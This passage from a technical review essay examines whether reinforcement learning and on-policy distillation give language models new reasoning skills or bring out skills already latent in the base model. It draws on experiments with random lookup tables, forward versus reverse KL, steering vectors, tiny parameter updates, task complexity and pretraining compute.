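Kim and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do. If so, training the base model on its own correct answers should have much the same effect as training it on the RLVR model's correct answers. They collected up to eight correct answers per training problem from each model and fine-tuned the base model on each set separately.

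| Model | MATH500, 1.5B | MATH500, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Base model trained on its own correct answers | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Base model trained on the RLVR model's correct answers | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| RLVR model | 74.8 | 63.6 |

The paper gives the 1.5B base model's score as 60%, 60.6% and 62.6% in different places, so a gap of two points means little. The two training sets produced a much larger gap, although both consisted of correct answers to the same collection of problems. Training on the model's own answers barely helped, bringing it to 63.4%, while training on the other set brought it to 74.2%, level with the RLVR model. The model's own answers did raise its accuracy on the training problems from 64.0% to 74.7%, but little of that gain carried over to new problems.

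This is hard to explain if sharpening only means that the reward filters out wrong answers and training makes the remaining ones more common. The RLVR model's solutions contained something that the base model's typical correct answers lacked. Kim and colleagues go further and say that the base model could not produce solutions of this quality at all. However, they did not measure how probable the base model found those solutions, and Yue and colleagues found such solutions quite probable on the two problems they checked. RLVR may pick out the best of the base model's correct solutions, which a random sample of eight would mostly miss. It also makes wrong answers less likely over many rounds, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers never shows the model a mistake. Sharpening could therefore still explain the result if reinforcement learning selects among correct solutions as well as between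 right and wrong ones.

The table also casts doubt on the habits-only experiment. The 1.5B RLVR model's answers raised the base model to 74.2%, while solutions by QwQ-32B, a far stronger model, raised it only to 68%. Perhaps such a small student cannot make good use of QwQ-32B's long solutions. If so, we can infer little from the student's failure to gain coverage about what a larger student could learn from the same habits.

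### An arithmetic made of random tables

Tang and Yang avoided the question of what a base model already knows by inventing facts that no pretraining text could contain. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To apply table 1 to 1234 and 5678, a model looks up the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 8) and writes the four results, 8495. Because the entries are random, a model cannot work out one from the others and has to have learned each one.

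Problems combine tables in two ways. In a chain, each step uses the result of the previous step. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and then joins them, so it has to go back to an earlier result. The chain and tree below use the same four numbers and three tables.

| Step | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 1234, 5678 → 8495 | 1234, 5678 → 8495 |
| Table 2 | 8495, 9012 → 7688 | 9012, 3456 → 9508 |
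| Table 3 | 7688, 3456 → 7701 | 8495, 9508 → 7122 |

The test problems have seven steps. Tang and Yang first taught a student 20 of their 25 tables, along with chains but no branching trees. They then made three teachers by training copies of this student further: one on the five held-out tables, one on trees that used only the familiar tables, and one on both. They used an unchanged copy of the student as a fourth teacher, to show what distillation does when the teacher has nothing to add. The specialised teachers scored almost 100% on what they had learned and close to zero on the rest.

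The team distilled each teacher on-policy into students built on four base models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. A seven-step tree can be arranged in 429 ways, and 128 of these appeared in neither the teachers' training nor the distillation. The results below are averages over the four students.

| Teacher | Test | Correct at first answer | Correct within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trees | Trees of unseen shapes | 79.1 | 88.1 |
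| Unchanged copy | Trees of unseen shapes | 0.7 | |
| Trained on held-out tables | One step with a held-out table | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Unchanged copy | One step with a held-out table | 0.03 | |
| Trained on held-out tables | Chains of held-out tables | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Students thus learned a general way of working through trees, including shapes they had not been shown, but gave few fully correct answers when using the new tables. The 13.1% understates what they learned, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. A student that knew 60% of the entries in every table would get all four digits right about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). In one mistake that Tang and Yang print, the student got only the first digit wrong, writing 0135 instead of 8135.

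The gain on trees is better evidence of wider coverage than any comparison on AIME. Before distillation, the 4B student solved 1.45% of the trees in the distillation pool within 32 attempts, so it could have solved at most about 11% within 256 attempts and 37% within 1,024. After distillation, it solved 77% of trees with unseen shapes on the first attempt. Format cannot explain this gain, because the student already wrote out seven-step chains perfectly. Nor can memorised test answers, because the tables were random.

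### Forward and reverse KL

The students' failure to learn the tables came mostly from the training objective. The usual objective for on-policy distillation, which weights each token by the student's probability P, is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two models, so that the teacher's probability Q is the weight:

forward KL = Σₐ Q(a) log [Q(a) / P(a)]

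Suppose the correct next digit is 8. The teacher assigns probability 0.99 to 8 and 0.01 to 0, while the student assigns 0.001 to 8 and 0.999 to 0. Reverse KL is large, about 4.6, but all of it comes from the student's confidence in 0. The term for 8 is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.99), or about −0.007. Forward KL is about 6.8, and nearly all of it comes from the term for 8.

How fast the student learns depends on how strongly the objective raises the score that the student converts into a probability for 8. Forward KL raises this score in proportion to Q − P. Reverse KL raises it in proportion to P × [log(Q/P) + reverse KL], so its effect shrinks as P does.

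| Student's probability for 8 | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.989 |

A student model that gives the possible digits similar probabilities learns quickly under either objective. When its probability for the right digit is close to zero, only forward KL still corrects it strongly.

Ge and colleagues construct a case in which reverse KL makes a rare correct answer even rarer, although the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The student assigns probabilities of 0.001 to the correct answer, 0.899 to a popular wrong answer and 0.1 to another wrong answer. The teacher assigns them 0.002, 0.997 and 0.001. One training step raises the correct answer's score slightly but raises the popular wrong answer's score far more. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the correct answer's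 probability falls to 0.00097.

When Tang and Yang changed only the objective, from reverse to forward KL, accuracy on the held-out tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for the 4B Qwen student and from 32.95% to 94.10% for the 2B Gemma student. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training solutions made almost no difference to these scores. On trees, the choice between the two objectives hardly mattered: the Qwen student scored 76.8% with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. An objective that mixes the two gave the Qwen student higher scores on both tests, with 64.3% on the tables and 86.4% on the trees.

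Training the student on its own solutions did help with trees. Under forward KL, the Qwen student typically assigned a complete correct solution a probability of about 23% after training on the teacher's solutions and 45% after training on its own.

The weak push may not fully explain why the students failed to learn the tables. Tang and Yang observe that after training, the students spread their probability over several digits they could not tell apart. Such a student, giving the right digit a probability of about 0.1, would still get a useful push from reverse KL. The number of separate things to learn may also matter. One rule covers every tree, so small corrections from thousands of attempts add up, whereas the five held-out tables contain 500 unrelated entries.

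These results do not apply to all distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces produced the *s1* and *LIMO* students and all of DeepSeek's. It behaves like forward KL, in that, averaged over many traces, it pushes up each token in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it, so these students could well have learned facts from their teachers.

### News from 2026 and new competition problems

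Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with real questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on general instructions to make a student. They then trained one copy of the student on 809 questions about events of 2026, which could not have been in the base model's pretraining data, and another on worked solutions to competition problems. They used each copy as a teacher for on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

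| Model | Facts from 2026 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25 | 17.41 |
| Fact teacher | 84.55 | 13.93 |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24 | 43.78 |
| Student of the fact teacher | 9.64 | 19.40 |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75 | 23.88 |

The student learned none of the news, even though distillation used the same questions as the test. In mathematics, it went from solving 35 of 201 problems to 48, a gain of 6.5 points that closed about a quarter of the gap to its teacher. The fact teacher's student also solved four more problems, so this gain is much less certain than the gain on trees, especially as Tang and Yang ran every experiment with a single random seed. They also did not measure coverage on these problems, so the student may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

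On factual questions, Ge and colleagues found that their student's coverage with 1,024 attempts grew by about nine points, without any documents to consult. Accuracy rose by only about one point, from 9.5% to 10.5% with one teacher and 10.7% with the other. The gain in coverage may not mean that the student learned new facts. The questions concern people, places and works that often appear in pretraining text, so the student may already have stored many of the answers weakly. It could also have become better at guessing plausible names, which would make at least one correct guess in 1,024 more likely. Both explanations are much less likely to apply to the 2026 questions and the random tables.

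### Two meanings of knowledge

Kim and colleagues say that coverage grows only when a teacher brings new knowledge. Tang and Yang say that on-policy distillation brings hardly any new knowledge, yet their students solve trees that they could not come close to solving before. The conflict is mostly over what "knowledge" means. Tang and Yang use it for facts that no amount of reasoning could recover. Kim and colleagues never identify particular facts. They assume a problem requires no new knowledge if the base model solved it at least once in 256 attempts, so whatever the other problems require counts as knowledge, including a new way of arranging familiar steps.

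By that standard, solving the trees takes a lot of new knowledge. The 4B student would have solved at most 11% of them in 256 attempts, so Kim and colleagues' filter would have removed at least 89% of the trees it learned so much from. In their own experiment the filter removed less than 3% of the problems, because the student could already solve nearly all of them. Their experiment shows that practice on problems a model can already solve does little to extend what it can solve. That is compatible with the tree experiment, which shows that a teacher's corrections on problems the model can't solve can help it solve more, even when every fact is familiar. The tree result also agrees with what Yuan and colleagues report for learning to compose functions by reinforcement learning.

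Tang and Yang also found signs in the network's parameters that learning facts differs from learning combinations. In the 4B student, learning tables changed the last layers most, while learning trees mainly changed the early and middle layers. The similarity between the two sets of changes was at most 0.05, where 1 means identical directions. Unrelated changes to so many parameters would score near zero anyway, but the measure can detect overlap. When students learned trees with different objectives, their changes scored between 0.64 and 0.82.

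It is still unclear what DeepSeek's 1.5B student gained from its 800,000 samples. It may have learned theorems its base model lacked, or new ways to combine theorems the base model already had. One could test this by putting the relevant theorems in the base model's prompt and sampling again. If missing theorems were the obstacle, the base model's coverage should rise to the student's level.

### Does on-policy distillation need its teacher?

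Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* that the teacher's judgments may not matter in on-policy distillation, though both experiments above assume that they do. In the version Ding and Zhang study, training raises the probability of a token the student wrote if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the teacher gives it a lower one. They checked how teachers treated the final answers in 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. A 4B teacher discouraged 20.4% of the correct answers and encouraged 40.8% of the wrong ones. A 235B teacher discouraged 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones. Part of this may reflect small differences in how teacher and student write answers. But when they trained only on solutions with these misleading signals, the student improved about as fast as usual.

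Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They applied the same fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens in each solution that the student had found least probable, whether those tokens were good or bad. The student improved about as much on AIME 2024 as with a real teacher, and its answers grew longer in the same way. When they used a fixed reward instead, its output soon became garbled. They developed the penalty into a method called OPSA, which penalizes tokens more where the student is less certain what to write next. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

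| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode off, before training | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| Thinking mode off, after GRPO | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Thinking mode off, after on-policy distillation | 22.2 | 54.4 |
| Thinking mode off, after OPSA | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Thinking mode on, before training | 35.2 | 71.1 |
| Thinking mode on, after OPSA | 40.7 | 72.2 |

The result depends heavily on the student. Qwen3-1.7B has a thinking mode that makes it write a long trace before it answers, and Ding and Zhang trained it with this mode off. Turning the mode on raises its accuracy from 9.6% to 35.2% without any training. OPSA brought back much the same behaviour with the mode off. On AIME 2024, the average answer grew from about 4,500 tokens to 23,000. Most of the gain disappeared when Ding and Zhang excluded from training the places where words such as "wait" or "but" were among the most likely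 next words. With thinking mode on, OPSA added one problem out of 90 to the student's coverage. Ding and Zhang say that the method may do little to expand what a model can explore.

This is a very clear case of elicitation, and it should make us suspicious of any on-policy distillation result that starts from a model with its reasoning switched off. It does not show that a teacher cannot help a student that lacks an ability. A penalty on rare tokens also penalizes correct steps that are rare, so it is unlikely to teach a student to solve trees that it almost never solved before, though Tang and Yang did not test this.

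*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. As Tang and Yang summarise it, on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher offers capabilities beyond those the student encountered in its own training. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* also showed that a teacher with extra post-training can help a student more than a stronger teacher trained with the same recipe as the student.

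*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* follows this up by training DeepSeek's 1.5B student with two different teachers: DeepSeek's 7B student, made in the same way, and JustRL-1.5B, which is the 1.5B student after further reinforcement learning. The student improved with JustRL-1.5B but not with the 7B model, whether both teachers had solved all the training problems or failed them all. A second student, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, showed the same pattern.

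These results are consistent with Ding and Zhang's claim that a teacher need not know the right answers, but they fit less well with the idea that the teacher can be left out altogether. If any pressure against improbable tokens were enough, the 7B model should have helped too, since a teacher tends to give many of its student's rarer tokens a lower probability than the student does. The student evidently picked up some change that reinforcement learning had made to JustRL-1.5B's probabilities.

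That change need not be a new ability. JustRL-1.5B has the same size and pretraining as its student, so it has no additional pretraining knowledge to pass on. When Ge and colleagues distilled it into that student, accuracy in mathematics rose by 15.3 points, while coverage with 1,024 attempts fell from 87.5% to 85.0%. They also examined the same student after distillation from a 7B teacher that had likewise been trained with reinforcement learning. The original model gave the distilled model's solutions a higher average probability than its own. One problem asks how many digits 8⁵ · 5¹⁰ · 15⁵ has. The original model solved it in 221 of 1,024 attempts, and the distilled one in 893. In the solutions that Ge and colleagues print, both models rewrite the number as 2¹⁵ · 3⁵ · 5¹⁵. The original then estimates its logarithm, while the distilled model pairs the twos with the fives to get 243 · 10¹⁵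 and counts the digits.

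## Whether the skill is already inside the base model

Tang and Yang's student models learned to work through trees by combining steps they already knew. Whether this counts as a new skill depends on what was already in the network. Because coverage can miss a skill that a model has but rarely uses, some researchers have searched a base model's activations for the mechanisms behind reasoning and tried to switch them on directly. Others have measured how much information they must add to a model before it reasons well. They argue that if a few hundred bytes are enough, most of the skill must have been there already.

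### Switching on reasoning steps in a base model

At each token, every layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. This shifts the activations in one direction, and some directions correspond to recognisable behaviours, such as refusing a request or checking a result.

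Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering vectors to test whether base models can already carry out the individual steps of a reasoning trace. To sort the steps into categories, they first had reasoning models answer 12,102 exam questions and averaged the activations over each sentence of the answers. They then trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each average from at most three directions. Because it had only 5 to 50 directions to choose from, the network had to group sentences that played similar roles in the reasoning. Another language model read examples from each group and named it, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Arithmetic Computation". Ten to twenty categories were enough to describe the traces reasonably well. In a later check, a person labelled 15 categories without seeing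 the model's names, and 14 of the labels matched those names fully or partly.

The team then trained one vector per category in the base model. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they ran the base model on a reasoning model's solution and marked each place where the base model predicted a different next token. They used the reasoning model's activations to assign each place to a category, then adjusted that category's vector until adding it made the base model predict the reasoning model's token.

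To answer a new question, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along. The reasoning model's activations indicate which kind of step should come next, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. In the first version of the paper, the system also tried the vector at several strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model found most probable. That version reported these scores, with each cell giving the accuracy of the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model:

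| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | Gap recovered | MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8 | no gap | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek's 8B student | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4 | 56% | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek's 14B student | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 65% | 59.1 / 74.6 / 85.7 | 58% |
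| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's 32B student | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8 | 82% | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4 | 58% | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4 | 91% |

On GSM8K, the larger Qwen models start so close to their reasoning versions that the percentage of the gap closed means little. The 82%, for example, is a gain of 1.8 points on a gap of 2.2. MATH500 leaves more room for improvement, and the steered Qwen2.5-32B scored almost as high as QwQ-32B with a vector applied at only 12% of its tokens. But even the 7B Qwen base model solves nearly all MATH500 problems given enough attempts, so these results can show only that steering makes a Qwen model more reliable, not that it lets the model solve problems it could never solve by repeated sampling.

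The title's claim that reasoning models learn "when" depends on a smaller effect than the 91% suggests. Besides the category vectors, the system has a general vector trained on random stretches of the reasoning model's text. With QwQ-32B on MATH500, this vector alone raised the score from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 64% of the total improvement. Adding category vectors at random moments brought the score to 77.8%, and adding random directions instead brought it to 77.2%. The right vectors at the right moments brought it to 84.4%, so choosing and timing the steps accounted for about 7 points of the 21-point improvement.

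The 2026 revision adds models that another group had trained from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone. Steering recovers about 76% of the gap for these models, but only about 11% for distilled students. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning mostly puts existing steps to better use while distillation adds something that the base model lacks.

But there are other possible explanations. The training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek's students often write much longer solutions. The categories may also have missed what matters in a distilled student's traces. For the 14B student on MATH500, 82% of the added vectors belonged to "Problem Restatement", 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", and less than 1% to computation. Whatever skills a base model has, it is unlikely to solve many more problems if it receives mostly cues to restate them.

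### Could the vectors themselves contain the skill?

Because the vectors are trained on the reasoning model's tokens, they might add a skill to the base model instead of activating one it already has. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors contain too little information to dictate the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. The vectors are too small to store all those answers, but a technique that works on many problems takes up far less space. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each vector has 1,536 numbers, so 15 vectors have 23,040, or about 370,000 bits at 16 bits per number. In the revision, a small network also sets the strength of each vector, and for a model of that size, the network's first layer adds almost 800,000 weights.

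The reasoning model also supplies information while the base model is solving the problem. Each choice among 15 categories can convey up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. If a solution has 500 tokens and 12% of them receive a vector, the choices can convey up to about 234 bits. That is too little to specify the whole solution, but it may be enough to convey a plan. In the earlier twelve-step example, a helper that indicates at each point whether to compute, check or start again would provide much of what was missing.

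The experiments thus support the claim that individual steps are "latent" in the mechanistic sense, at least in larger Qwen models, but not that the ability to put them in order is. A useful control would be to train vectors the same way in a model that surely cannot reason, such as a very early pretraining checkpoint. If the vectors helped there too, they would have to be supplying some of the skill themselves.

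### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, avoided this problem by computing a vector from averages, without training it to produce any particular text. They studied backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another, in DeepSeek's 8B student. GPT-4o marked where the student backtracked in 300 traces. The vector is then

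v = (average activations shortly before backtracking) − (average activations over all the places sampled)

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector reflects something that happens before the student writes "Wait".

Ward and colleagues computed a second vector from the activations of the student's base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read the same traces, which it would not have written itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would score near 0. Adding the base model's vector to the student's activations made the student backtrack about as much as adding its own vector did. Random noise and vectors for other behaviours had much weaker effects. But neither the student's vector nor the base model's made the base model backtrack.

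The base model evidently has a signal that distinguishes the moments before backtracking, perhaps a sign that something in the argument is doubtful, but the signal does not make it backtrack. The vector from the base model also does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so later layers of the student must convert the signal into behaviour. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. Mechanistically, then, part of what backtracking requires was already in the base model, and distillation connected the signal to the behaviour.

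This is one behaviour in one model, and Ward and colleagues measured it by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that changed its approach using different words would not be counted. The signal is also active in many places where the student does not backtrack, and sometimes absent where the student does, so it is probably one of several that matter. The choice of Llama also matters, because Qwen models backtrack even before distillation, as Sun and colleagues noted. For the same pair of Llama models, steering recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500, even with vectors trained for the purpose. Both experiments suggest that Llama-3.1-8B had less of its student's reasoning ability ready to use than the larger Qwen models had of their students' ability.

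### The word "To"

Steering vectors can also show what reinforcement learning changes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RLVR to train only a vector at each layer. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 14.3% to 42.9%. Training all of its weights gave 43.8%, and training a single vector at a middle layer gave 40.0%.

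The vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it can only make some tokens more probable than others. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To find the area, we …". This vector alone raised the average to 29.4%. Writing "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer raised the average by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

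The starting score of 14.3% also makes the effect of training look larger than it is, because it comes from ordinary sampling. The untrained model scores 24.8% when it always picks its most probable token. The word "To" adds 10 to 11 points in that setting too, bringing the score to about 35%, so about 70% of the gain from full training is available without any training. This is elicitation in the sense that it needs very little information, and it fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards greatly improve the same model.

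Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less. Full training raised its average to 26.4%, compared with 21.5% for the untrained model picking its most probable tokens. No single opening word had as strong an effect.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained in the base model gave the instruct version 55% of the benefit of its own vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave many of the useful directions in place. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. All of these vectors come from reinforcement learning, so they are not direct evidence of what training on a teacher's traces changes.

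### Thirteen trained numbers

If so few changes can do so much, the next step is to find out how few are enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the trained part of the model to a handful of numbers. For each weight matrix W, their method computes the directions along which W acts most strongly, and freezes them as U, Σ and V. It then trains only a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ:

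W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random matrix that spreads one trained number over several directions. Many layers can share the same list, so the entire update can be as small as a single number. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K with an update of thirteen numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on that test from 76% to 91%. This may overstate the gain in reasoning, because the same paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation. The 12-point gap between the untrained model's two scores suggests that the prompt or the answer format made a large difference. Harder tests are more informative. The first number in each row below is the size of the update.

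| Trained numbers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | |
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| None | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 78.6 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

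Training thirteen parameters gave the instruct model two thirds of the average gain from training all its weights, and training 196 gave it 87%. With 196 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned, got 29% of the gain from full training. With 392 it got 70%, but still solved four fewer AIME problems than with full training. Instruction tuning may therefore be part of why the instruct model is so easy to adapt. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

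Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training changes only the style, for instance by making answers longer. The thirteen numbers they trained take up 26 bytes, which is certainly too little to store a knowledge of algebra. But this argument applies to reinforcement learning. When they trained the model by next-token prediction on GSM8K's solutions instead, thirteen numbers brought it to only 83% and 120 numbers to 84%. That method worked best with at least a million numbers.

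Their explanation is that a reward provides at most one bit per solution, which indicates whether the answer is right. A written solution provides far more bits, but most concern wording, and training does not separate these from the ones that matter. On this account, a distilled student needs a large update partly because it is also learning how its teacher writes, so a large update is not evidence that it has learned new mathematics. However, Morris and colleagues did not test long traces from a strong reasoning model, so the smallest update that could hold what *s1* or *LIMO* taught is unknown.

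### The shortest program that does the job

Examples, trained numbers and prompts are hard to compare because they come in different units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* converts them all into bits. Its measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

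The program can use the model's weights, θ, and standard software libraries without adding to its length. Everything else counts, including prompts, training examples and added weights.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best at each length. Some programs contain only a prompt, some contain training examples and run the training, and some contain ready-made extra weights. The researchers used the model to compress the text in prompts and examples, so text to which it assigns a fairly high probability takes up little space. Each result is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist.

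On GSM8K, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage, before Olmo 3's midtraining on reasoning traces, so that midtraining cannot explain the result. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary pretraining supplies most of what grade-school mathematics requires. It also addresses a gap in *s1* and *LIMO*, which both started from an instruct model.

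Pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their highest scores. Olmo 3 7B levelled off at 67.6% with about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score of 58.4%. After the developers' own post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved either post-trained model. According to the paper, strong performance after post-training takes less than a kilobyte.

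The figure in gigabytes is probably far too high. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes, so the program for SmolLM3 is about as long as a full copy of the model. The GSM8K training data takes up only about 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter, provided the training gives the same result each time. The drop after post-training may also be partly specific to this test, because both developers had included GSM8K's training problems in their post-training data.

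Task complexity counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes came from reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems. Each run made three passes through the data and sampled four solutions per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 solutions, and they tried several learning rates. A skill can therefore have a very short description and still take a lot of training to bring out. Task complexity is close to the sense of "latent" that depends on how little information training must supply, but it shows only that a small change exists, not that a small amount of training data would be enough to find it.

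### Why a few bits can still specify a new skill

An adaptation of a few hundred bytes could still add a skill, because a short instruction can specify a procedure that its recipient has never used. Suppose someone can do long division but has never learned how to find the largest number that divides both 8,633 and 8,051. Trying out factors would take a long time, but they could find it with one rule: divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat with those two until the remainder is 0. The last number they divided by is the answer.

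> 8,633 = 1 × 8,051 + 582
> 8,051 = 13 × 582 + 485
> 582 = 1 × 485 + 97
> 485 = 5 × 97 + 0

The answer is 97. The rule, Euclid's algorithm, fits in under 200 bytes uncompressed, and it lets the person solve a whole class of problems that were previously out of reach in practice. They already knew every operation it uses, but not the order in which to apply them or the rule for when to stop.

Tang and Yang's trees are a similar case. A few sentences could describe how to work through any tree, yet the 4B student almost never solved one before distillation. This skill might well be latent in terms of task complexity, because a short program would bring it out, but it would count as transfer under the coverage test.

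A short program can hold new facts. The five tables that Tang and Yang's students failed to learn contain 500 random digits. Each digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all five tables need about 1,660 bits (208 bytes), less than half the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The tables' small size doesn't mean that a base model already knew them. A program of a few thousand bits could include several formulas that the model lacked.

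If the program is short, the adaptation can't have supplied most of the knowledge the task requires. Nobody could fit arithmetic, the meaning of English word problems and a general method for solving them into 545 bytes, so pretraining must have supplied nearly all of this for GSM8K. But a small missing part can still determine whether the model solves a problem.

There is no comparable measurement for the problems on which the two views differ most, such as the harder AIME questions. If the base model needed one bit to encode each token, a thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each would make a program of about ten million bits, more than 2,000 times the length of the Olmo 3 program. Many of those bits would specify the wording of the traces, and a far shorter program might work as well. One could look for such a program by training progressively smaller updates on the same traces and recording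 which problems the student can no longer solve. Problems it still solves with a very small update would need little beyond what the base model already contains, though they might still require combining it in a new way.

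## Whether pretraining compute sets the ceiling

If pretraining supplies most of what a student needs, the base model limits how far distillation can take it. Regulators can count FLOP (arithmetic operations) but not ability, so a cap on training compute relies on the further claim that pretraining compute determines that limit. Suppose two base models took the same number of FLOP to train, but distillation on the same traces made one a strong reasoner and left the other a weak one. Each base model would have limited its student, but compute would not explain the difference between the students.

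The compute claim also has a weaker version. For a given kind of data and training method, more compute may reliably produce a better base model, even if better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a particular result.

### The same traces in two Qwen models

A comparison in *LIMO* seems to support the compute claim. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and its successor Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same 817 examples. The scores below come from the first version of the paper, and the revision shows a similar gap.

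| | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 after the traces | 10.0 | 57.1 |
| MATH500 after the traces | 60.4 | 94.8 |
| Pretraining tokens | about 3 trillion | about 18 trillion |
| Estimated pretraining compute | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last row uses a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The token counts come from *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The 3 trillion figure is for the Qwen1.5 family, and the 32B model may have been trained on a different number. The newer model used six times as much compute if the older one was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times as much if it was trained on 4 trillion.

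But more than compute changed between the two models. Ye and colleagues credit the newer model's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. By Qwen2, the generation in between, the developer was using its own models to write some of the pretraining text and mixing in instruction data. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, existing language models also filtered and classified the text for Qwen2.5, and the instruct stage used more than a million samples. The developer had also post-trained both models, perhaps not equally well. Any of these changes could account for part of the 47-point gap.

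Ye and colleagues also don't report the older model's score before training on the traces. The gain would be about three AIME problems if the model started near zero, and nothing if it started at 10%.

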